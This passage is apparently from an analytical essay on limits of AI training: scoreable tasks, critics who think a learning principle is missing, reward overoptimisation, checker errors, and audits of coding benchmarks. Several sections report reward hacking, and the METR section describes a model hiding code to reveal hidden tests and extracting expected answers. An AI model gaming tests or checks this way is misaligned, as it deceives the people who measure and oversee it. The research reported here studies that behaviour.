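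The software fix shows that a task can meet the conditions even if the score leaves out part of the result's quality. Karpathy says that models often write code that works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. When he asked models to keep simplifying a small program of his, they couldn't. He suspects that their training doesn't reward elegance, or doesn't reward it well enough, and sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing this.

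### Proving theorems and asking questions

The view looks strongest in mathematics, but it has a similar gap there. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), divides the subject into kinds of work that machines have taken over at different times. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, which computers took over in the twentieth century. Programs such as Mathematica then automated much of the work of solving equations and finding integrals. Machines are now taking over proof as well. That leaves choosing what to prove and, more important in Ord's view, opening up new fields.

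Ord argues that choosing questions is a separate skill because there are far too many to go through one by one. The number of possible statements that fit on one line of a journal can exceed the number of particles in the observable universe. The unit distance problem, for example, asks how many pairs among $n$ points can be exactly one unit apart. A machine that proved one true statement every microsecond would not reach it before the last stars burned out. Recognising interesting statements wouldn't help, because the machine would still have to look at each one. Mathematicians somehow find the good questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

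This argument is convincing against working through every possible statement, but language models produce statements that resemble the ones mathematicians have written, which already excludes nearly all the nonsense. Ord allows that the ability to find good questions may have come as a by-product of pretraining, or of learning to prove things, but he objects that there is very little evidence either way. Nobody has a good benchmark for the quality of a mathematical question, so there is no good score to train on.

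He also tries to measure how much of the work lies in the question. If a statement takes $n$ bits to write down, then asking whether it is true already supplies $n-1$ of them, and the answer supplies only the last. That is correct, but it measures how much there is to specify, not how hard the answer is to find. For example, whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is a single bit, and mathematicians have been trying to determine it since 1859.

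The historical evidence is more persuasive. Ord says that somebody could have explained the main ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, with drawings in the sand, yet it took another two thousand years for anyone to think of them. An inability to prove theorems can't explain that delay. Sanderson gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, where mathematicians had to develop two large bodies of theory, on elliptic curves and on modular forms, before anyone could ask the question that connected them. A model can easily propose new concepts, but mathematicians may take a century to find out which were worth having, which is too late for any training run to use their verdict as a score.

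Patel replied in November that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. This is a good answer to anyone who thought that solving hard problems required that ability. It doesn't show that AI can ask such questions, since people had posed the problem. Ord had already conceded that AI might acquire the ability very quickly.

### What would count against the view

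If this view is right, progress should be rapid whenever engineers find a way to score or simulate a task, and slow elsewhere even as spending on training grows. Computer use should improve quickly once good imitations of websites become cheap to build. Models' code should become correct sooner than it becomes elegant, and AI should keep solving mathematicians' questions for some time before it produces many that they want to work on.

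A model would most clearly refute this view if it were trained only on short, checkable tasks and then matched the best people at long work for which it had never received a score. Patel treats whether this could happen as an open empirical question, and asks what would happen if companies spent a trillion dollars on training environments instead of billions. A cheaper test would be to let such a model run several dozen small businesses for two years and compare the results with those of experienced founders. A single business might succeed by luck, so the test would need that many, and it would be valid only if the developer hadn't trained the model on simulated businesses.

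If a model trained on scores from a panel of judges wrote a fine novel, that wouldn't refute the view, because the judges would have provided the scores that the view says training needs. But if almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, a defender of the view could explain away any success by finding a score afterwards. To avoid this, both sides would have to agree before the test which tasks count as unscored.

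## The view that a principle is missing

On the middle view, engineers could repair each weak spot by building a better simulator or a better judge. A third group doubts that such repairs would ever produce human-level intelligence. Its members think the learning method itself lacks something, though they disagree about what.

Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, dates his doubts about scaling to March 2022, when he argued that deep learning as a whole was hitting a wall and that better word prediction isn't the same as comprehension. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, joked in reply that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. LeCun now runs a company founded on the belief that language models can't reach human level. This is only a partial reversal, since he still uses deep learning. Marcus also lists failures, such as xAI's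 Grok 3 mislabelling the parts of a bicycle in February 2025. Such lists go out of date within months, so arguments about how systems learn are more useful here.

### Sutton and Javed: learning from experience

Richard Sutton thinks language models learn from the wrong thing. He said in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that they learn what a person would say in a given situation, but not what will happen next. If events contradict a model's output, the model doesn't change. He also thinks the model has no goal, because its predictions don't affect the text that arrives.

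Patel objected that a model trained to solve olympiad problems does have a goal. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, but said that working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the world behaves. By June 2026 he was arguing that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. The mathematical results that AI companies claimed later that year are hard to reconcile with this, unless the evaluation came from outside the model, for example from a proof checker. In that case, the limit applies only where no outside check exists, which is the middle view.

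Sutton wants an agent that learns from its own stream of sensations, actions and rewards for as long as it runs. It has a policy (what to do), a value function (how well things are going), a perception component, and a model of what its actions lead to. It improves the value function by temporal difference learning:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big].$$

Here $V(s)$ is the predicted long-term reward from situation $s$, $r$ is the reward on the way to the next situation $s'$, $\alpha$ is a step size, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In chess, $V$ can be the chance of winning. If taking a piece raises $V$ from 0.5 to 0.7, the bracketed term is 0.2 (with $r=0$ and $\gamma=1$), and this rise reinforces the move long before the game ends. Sutton thinks the same process could guide an agent through the ten years it takes to build a company.

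This would help with long tasks that get a single score at the end. However, a chess program learns to recognise a good position from a huge number of finished games, and an agent running a company could not practise on a huge number of companies first. The agent would have to judge its progress by generalising from other experience, and Sutton told Patel that the field has no good automated methods for that. He said that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it is trained on, but nothing in it favours a solution that also works on other problems.

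Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that more compute wouldn't remove the need for lifelong learning, because of what they call the big world hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes it as the claim that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Sutton's example is a new employee, who becomes useful by learning what particular clients and colleagues want. Nobody could have taught all of this in advance. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he argued that a larger model would still be small compared with the world, partly because the world contains other minds as complex as its own (reported in The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalises the idea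 by treating the agent as a computation that a finite part of the environment carries out. On this treatment, the environment necessarily has more capacity than any agent inside it.

Although the world is bigger than any model of it, a small model can still be good enough. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the hypothesis with a rival idea, that as models improve they converge on the same representation of reality. If they do, an agent trained in learned simulators might cope with the real world without further training. It would still have to find out what a particular client wants, but perhaps it could keep notes and read them later. Sutton thinks such knowledge should go into the network's weights. It is uncertain whether notes can replace updating the weights, especially for skills that people can't put into words.

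Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build such an agent. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* (2026) describes their first result, a method called NetworkIDBD. Ordinary gradient descent uses one step size $\eta$ for every parameter. Sutton's older method, IDBD, learns a separate one for each:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

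Suppose a program predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's and from a hundred random numbers. Corrections to the weight on today's temperature tend to go in the same direction, so that weight's step size grows. Corrections to the other weights mostly cancel out, so their step sizes shrink and the program stops learning from noise. NetworkIDBD extends this method to neural networks. In the lab's own tests, it found the real pattern where ordinary gradient descent didn't.

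The full design, called OaK (for "options and knowledge"), would also invent its own sub-problems. A baby who hears a toy make a rattling sound might try to make the sound again, learn to shake the toy, and so learn what shaking does. Similarly, OaK is supposed to create a sub-problem from each feature it notices, learn a way of behaving to solve it, and include the behaviour's effects in its world model.

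OaK doesn't work yet. Sutton told the MIT audience that it needs reliable continual learning, that "we don't have it yet", and that this is the main reason he can't show large-scale examples. He has since called the tendency of networks to lose old skills "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, but a cure would have to work at scale before it gave much reason to favour OaK over systems that already work at scale.

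He also rejects having models write their own training data. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix* quotes him as saying that nobody can make synthetic data "for other people's minds", and that any simulation of the physical world is microscopic compared with the real thing. The article notes that these objections are much weaker in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

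### LeCun: a model of the world for planning

LeCun thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world that would let them plan. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion. In March 2026 he said language models were becoming really good at writing code, but "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (The News International, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*).

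His proposed mechanism is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A video model that predicts every pixel spends much of its effort on details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. JEPA instead predicts an abstract summary of what comes next, as Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* explains. In a simple version, an encoder $E$ turns the present scene $x$ and the later scene $y$ into lists of numbers, and a predictor $P$ estimates the second list from the first and the action $a$. Training lowers

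$$L = \big\|P(E(x),a) - E(y)\big\|^2.$$

An encoder that gave every scene the same list would score perfectly while learning nothing, so engineers have to add something to prevent this. Once the model works, a machine can plan by trying out sequences of actions in it and choosing one that reaches its goal.

On this view, more compute wouldn't help, because text leaves out most of what people know about objects and movement, and predicting every detail of raw video wastes computation. This is a reasonable case for changing the objective, but JEPA is still a neural network trained by gradient descent, so LeCun is asking for a smaller change than Sutton. It isn't entirely clear how far LeCun wants to replace language models. Techniques de l'Ingénieur describes world models as complementing them, while *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July LeCun still considered language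 models a dead end.

An older argument of LeCun's, from talks in 2023, has held up less well. If a model has a probability $\varepsilon$ of going wrong at each token, its chance of producing $n$ tokens without a mistake is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about 37% for a thousand tokens and 0.005% for ten thousand. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Models trained to reason correct their own mistakes, which is how they can work on one problem for hours.

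### Chollet: efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the first ARC puzzles and co-founded ARC Prize, thinks AI researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task tells you little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with hand-written rules or unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. With some of the notation removed, his formula is

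$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\Big[\,\omega_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\Big].$$

The average is over tasks $T$, each with a weight $\omega_T$, and the sum is over possible courses of training $C$ that lead to a given level of skill, each with probability $p_C$. $P_T$ is how much of the solution the system had built in, and $E_{T,C}$ is how much relevant information it took from experience. $GD_{T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty, meaning how much of the solution is missing from the training examples. Suppose two learners reach the same skill, both with a difficulty of 0.9 and built-in knowledge of 0.1. If one needs 0.2 units of experience and the other needs 0.8, the first scores 3 and the second scores 1. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program for each solution. The ARC puzzles are a practical substitute.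 They require only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects, and each has a new rule that the solver must work out from a few examples.

On this definition, training on more data can raise a model's skill without making it more intelligent. Chollet proposes to remedy this with program synthesis, in which a system builds a small program for each new problem out of reusable parts. There are too many possible programs to try them all, so a neural network would suggest which ones to try first.

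In June 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Chollet made his best-known criticism, that the company had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. In December 2024, after seeing o3's results on his puzzles, he acknowledged that it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models couldn't. He suggested that it might be searching for a program written in ordinary language. If so, reinforcement learning and extra computation had already supplied part of what he thought was missing. Astra needed few moves in the newer ARC Prize games, which also counts against the idea that current systems only replay stored skills, although the number of moves doesn't reflect how much training came before.

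### Sutskever: weak generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, was once closely associated with scaling. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students to explain how a model can do brilliantly on tests but make elementary mistakes at work. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first.

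Sutskever doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, according to TeamDay's *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans*. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to a new age of research. He thinks a better value function might help. He described a stroke patient who lost the ability to process emotion and became unable to make decisions, which suggests that emotions may help people judge how well they are doing before a task is over. But he wouldn't say how he planned to improve generalisation, so outsiders can assess the weakness he describes but not his solution.

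Sutskever's target also differs from the usual one. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. Sutskever imagines something like an extremely able 15-year-old who learns a job. A system that met this target could still know less on its first day than a language model does.

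### Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen: the theorists' version

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety and the brain, argues that the cortex runs a fairly compact learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. He sets out the case most fully in *Foom & Doom* (2025). The cortex has a similar structure throughout, and in people born blind, areas that normally handle vision take on other functions. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify all the connections in a brain. People can also learn quantum mechanics, which evolution can't have prepared them for. So Byrnes thinks the genome supplies a general way of learning, and drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem that determine what a person finds rewarding.

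These observations make a compact algorithm plausible, but they don't show that it differs from the ones we have, since the code for training a transformer is also short. Byrnes therefore also argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating what people wrote, while people invented language, science and technology with nothing to imitate. In his view, more compute would improve the imitation without turning it into invention. He also expects the brain's algorithm to run on fairly modest hardware, so he doesn't think a shortage of computation is holding researchers back. His argument is strong against pretraining alone but weaker against reinforcement learning, in which models can find solutions that no person wrote down. Human invention also took many people thousands of years, which makes it hard to compare fairly with a few months of training.

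Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that when a person explains a difficult idea well, we infer that they could also learn or invent others. But a language model has read the results of centuries of thinking, so it can give the same explanation without being able to do what originally produced the idea. He thinks models lack the process that creates new concepts, and that more text would only supply more finished concepts. He doesn't propose a mechanism for this process and thinks finding one will take difficult new insights. In 2023 he considered AGI more likely to arrive in 2037 than in 2027, though he thought a single insight might be enough.

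This is the hardest version to test, because a model can always combine old concepts in ways that look new. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a form of the general relativity test that would help a lot. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in about 1911, then see whether it could work out the theory that Einstein completed in 1915. To succeed, the model would have to come up with ideas that its training text didn't contain.

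### Must machines learn as people do?

Much of this case rests on comparisons with people or animals. Sutton told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. He also said that animals never learn from examples of correct behaviour. When an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, LeCun replied on 22 November 2026 that machines still couldn't match a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours. A reader answered that the teenager had already had 17 years of training (NDTV, 2026).

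A familiar reply is that a machine can do the same job by other means, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings and chess programs beat the world champion with far more search than any person could manage. Karpathy similarly thinks language models are less like animals than like ghosts distilled from human writing, and that developing them further is a legitimate path. Patel replied to Sutton in October 2025 that imitation could give a model a good starting point for learning from experience, according to Web Directions' *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*.

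Those who think a principle is missing can answer that aeroplanes still need lift, even though they don't flap their wings. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust, and George Cayley's important idea, in 1799, was to separate them, using a fixed wing for lift and a different device for thrust. He had to understand what a wing does before he could decide which parts of a bird to leave out. So the comparison with flight, like the one with squirrels, doesn't show whether a machine can do without continual learning.

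An argument for this view should give a reason that applies to any learner. The big world hypothesis does, since it concerns any agent smaller than its environment. It shows that such an agent must take in new facts after deployment, but not that it must change its weights to do so. Sutton's claim about animals gives no such reason, and it isn't clearly true of people either. Patel pointed out that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. Copying may nevertheless be very important for building human-level intelligence.

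Sutskever's comparison proves that a much better way of generalising exists, since people have it. But a machine that generalises poorly can make up for it with more practice, as long as practice is available. A model that needs a million attempts to learn what a person learns in ten will cost more to train, but it can still end up better than the person. For work that nobody can repeat or simulate, a model must learn from little experience to reach human level, unless skills it practised elsewhere carry over.

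## What happens when a measure of quality is optimised hard

Extra practice can make up for weak generalisation only if the practice score keeps tracking quality. Engineers usually check a score on the kinds of output that models already produce, but training then pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, including outputs that the score overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quote Goodhart's law, the usual statement of this problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

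### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues studied how far engineers can optimise against a reward model before the outputs get worse. Paying people to rate enough outputs would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

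They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ selection, in which the model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved the outputs from the starting model's, they took the square root of the KL divergence and called it $d$. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so it grows slowly with the number of answers. The gold score followed these two curves:

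$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ how fast the improvement wears off. Each method has its own values.

For a made-up example of best-of-$n$, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, so the gold score is $d(1 - 0.25d)$. It is 0.75 at $d=1$, peaks at 1 when $d=2$, falls back to 0.75 at $d=3$ and reaches zero at $d=4$. A distance of 2 corresponds to picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of about 150, and a distance of 4 to picking it out of about 24 million. On average, the answer picked from 24 million would be no better than the first one the model wrote, although its proxy score would be much higher. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak instead of twice.

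The researchers chose the formula for the best-of-$n$ curve from results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the downturn. Suppose the proxy score is quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores two points above average is then expected to be one point above average in quality, with noise accounting for the other point. A higher score therefore still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

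Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the results. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but didn't exploit the proxy more. The experiment's main weakness is that a gold model stood in for human raters. Human raters sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, so the gap between their ratings and actual quality adds to the gap this experiment measured.

### The same effect with newer models

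Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Under simplifying assumptions they proved that the gain in quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence the engineers allow, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the data term, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm.

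In the experiments, $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the best achievable gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly. Aouad and colleagues used no human raters, and they selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training the language model.

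*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) reports a small experiment that avoids the problem of an imperfect gold model by using a task whose true score a program can compute. A set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can determine exactly which features are responsible for each decision. A 4-billion-parameter language model had to explain the decisions, and its true score depended on citing the responsible features and no others.

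Training on the true score raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on rules the model hadn't seen. A fresh run used a flawed score, which measured only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. The flawed score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, which can never make a sufficient list insufficient. In one case it cited eight features when only three mattered. In all ten repeat runs, training on the flawed score led to a lower true score than training on the true one, but the gap varied, and in three runs it was small enough to be due to chance.

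Not every flaw had this effect. When the score checked only the final decision, the model's attempts earned perfect scores almost from the start, so in 137 of 150 training steps all attempts tied and the model learned nothing. Errors that mostly left the ranking of explanations intact did no harm. The 2026 paper *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a simple example of why such errors can be harmless. If a score is always too high by the same amount, best-of-$n$ picks the same answers as it would without the error. Whether an imperfect score produces a rise followed by a fall therefore depends on whether its errors favour the outputs that optimisation can reach.

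### Checkers that make mistakes

Programs that check answers make mistakes too, although persuasive wording can't sway them as it can a reward model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, found that rule-based checkers for mathematics seldom accept wrong answers but typically reject 7–14% of correct ones. Software tests tend to make the opposite mistake, accepting wrong code because they don't cover the cases it gets wrong.

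Researchers disagree about how much wrongly accepted answers matter in training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts, one in which these answers have little effect and another in which training amplifies them. According to Gupta and Joshi, most of the disagreement disappears once you separate random errors from errors that a model can learn to cause.

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, regardless of what else the answer contains. If $r^*$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

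$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

GRPO subtracts the average score of the attempts, which removes the first term and leaves the correct signal multiplied by $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, $J$ is 0.7, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. With 50% reversed, $J$ is zero and the model learned nothing. Some models are more fragile, and one collapsed at 30%.

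Checker errors that a model can trigger are much worse. In an arithmetic experiment, researchers made the checker accept wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage, because even a rare error can ruin a training run if the model comes across it and can repeat it.

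This failure is also hard to detect from training records alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, compare two possible situations with the same checker, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which some are wrong. The model writes the same answers and gets the same rising rewards in both, so the training records have the same distribution and no analysis of them alone can tell the situations apart. The proof assumes that the records contain no other evidence about correctness, which is why an outside check can help.

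### Two coding benchmarks

Software tests are central to the case for verifiable rewards, and in 2026 OpenAI audited two benchmarks that use them. Engineers use these benchmarks to compare finished models, but similar tests supply rewards in training.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution fails if it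 gives the function another name.

The 138 problems weren't a random sample, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 bad problems out of 500, or 16%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. Models could still pass some of the bad problems by reproducing memorised solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task didn't state, apparently memorised from the project's release notes.

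OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review confirmed by a researcher marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers marked 249. Yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects'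 histories.

These audits show that the same measure can underrate a model that writes correct code in an unexpected way and overrate one that has memorised the answer. They don't rule out real progress.

### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

Measurement is even harder when the model cheats. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software set-up. METR defines cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

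| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting attempts where the model cheated as failures may underestimate it, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures the model's skill at getting past the test, which is a real ability but different from solving the tasks.

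We can't tell from the measurement why the model cheated. Training on exploitable checkers is a plausible cause, but METR says the wording of the prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says the review concerned confidential information and changed none of its conclusions.

### What the remedies achieve

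The simplest remedy is to stop early. A KL penalty is supposed to do better by keeping the model near its starting point, but in the 2022 experiment the gold score at any given distance from that point was the same with or without the penalty, so it worked just like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early avoids the fall in the gold score but doesn't raise its peak, and engineers need an independent measure of quality to know where the peak is.

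If engineers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model $k$ times during optimisation, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain in quality of $\beta d \ln k$. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, with diminishing gains.

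Penalising a particular flaw can backfire, because a model can exploit the penalty too. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to shorten mathematical solutions with an existing reward that favoured brevity. The score kept rising while the reasoning shrank towards a bare answer, and accuracy on one test was 63.4%, compared with 78.2% without the length reward. They did better by rewarding conciseness only when the answer was correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had earlier studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and found the same kind of curve. Correcting for length didn't cure overoptimisation there and may have made it worse.

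For random checker errors there is a neat correction. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the reward $\tilde r$ with an unbiased one, which follows from the equation above:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

With the earlier error rates of 10% and 20%, an accepted answer gets about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Right answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. But this correction requires engineers to know the error rates, which change if the model learns to trigger false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi found no tests of such corrections against errors that a model learns to cause.

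Using several judges helps less than one might hope, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, the combined votes of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. A survey that cites this study found no tests of methods for combining correlated judges during training.

The evidence for better tests is firmer, though the gains are uneven. Repairing the 18 worst test suites in one collection removed about half of the wrongly accepted code. Hardening the graders for AI agents cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing how often agents succeeded honestly. But one checker was far more accurate than the standard one on a fixed set of answers, and training with it improved the model by only 0.8 points.

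The remaining option is to check some accepted answers independently. Moya and colleagues used such audits to steer training, and in their language-model experiment wrong accepted answers became rarer and correct ones more common. But audits may have to be frequent. In another study in the survey, using a perfect checker at every tenth step meant that progress was only delayed where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing a collapse required the checker at every second step, and having a perfect checker available that often would already solve most of the original problem.

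### Is the flaw in optimisation or in measurement?

Arunkumar and colleagues provide the best evidence that the fault lies in the measure rather than in optimisation. The same model, trained by the same procedure, got better with the exact score and worse with the flawed one. On this reading, engineers should improve the measure. The proof by Moya and colleagues supports this too, since it shows that no change to the optimiser can guarantee a repair without new information about which answers are correct.

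The case for blaming optimisation is that a measure often works until it is optimised hard. In the worked example, the same proxy improves the answer when used to choose among 150 candidates but is useless when used to choose among 24 million. The harm done by an error in the measure also depends on whether the model finds it, and *Wrong the Same Way* reports that sharing parameters across prompts can suppress reward hacking as well as amplify it. So an engineer can't certify a score once and then optimise against it without limit.

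When optimising a score hard stops improving quality, an inaccurate score is a better explanation than a strong optimiser, because correcting the score removes the problem, while weakening the optimiser only delays it. But the score has to be accurate for every output that training can reach, and a stronger optimiser reaches more of them. Current methods can therefore optimise for quality up to a point that depends on the score. With formal proof, they can go very far before reaching that point, provided the formal statement matches the question. With learned reward models, extra computation soon stops helping unless people also improve the measure, and the results of Aouad and colleagues suggest that collecting more of the same ratings improves it slowly.

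## Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Even with perfect scoring, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can only reward what a model writes. If RLVR just makes good attempts more frequent, pretraining determines which problems the model can solve, and RLVR only makes it more reliable. If RLVR also creates new abilities, the model could improve well beyond its starting point, as happened with programs that learned Go from scratch. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by giving models hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same problems before and after RLVR.

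### What pass@k measures

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

For a set of problems, researchers average this over the set. They don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ attempts at each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

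$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. If one of ten attempts is correct and $k=5$, half the groups don't contain it, so the estimate is 50%.

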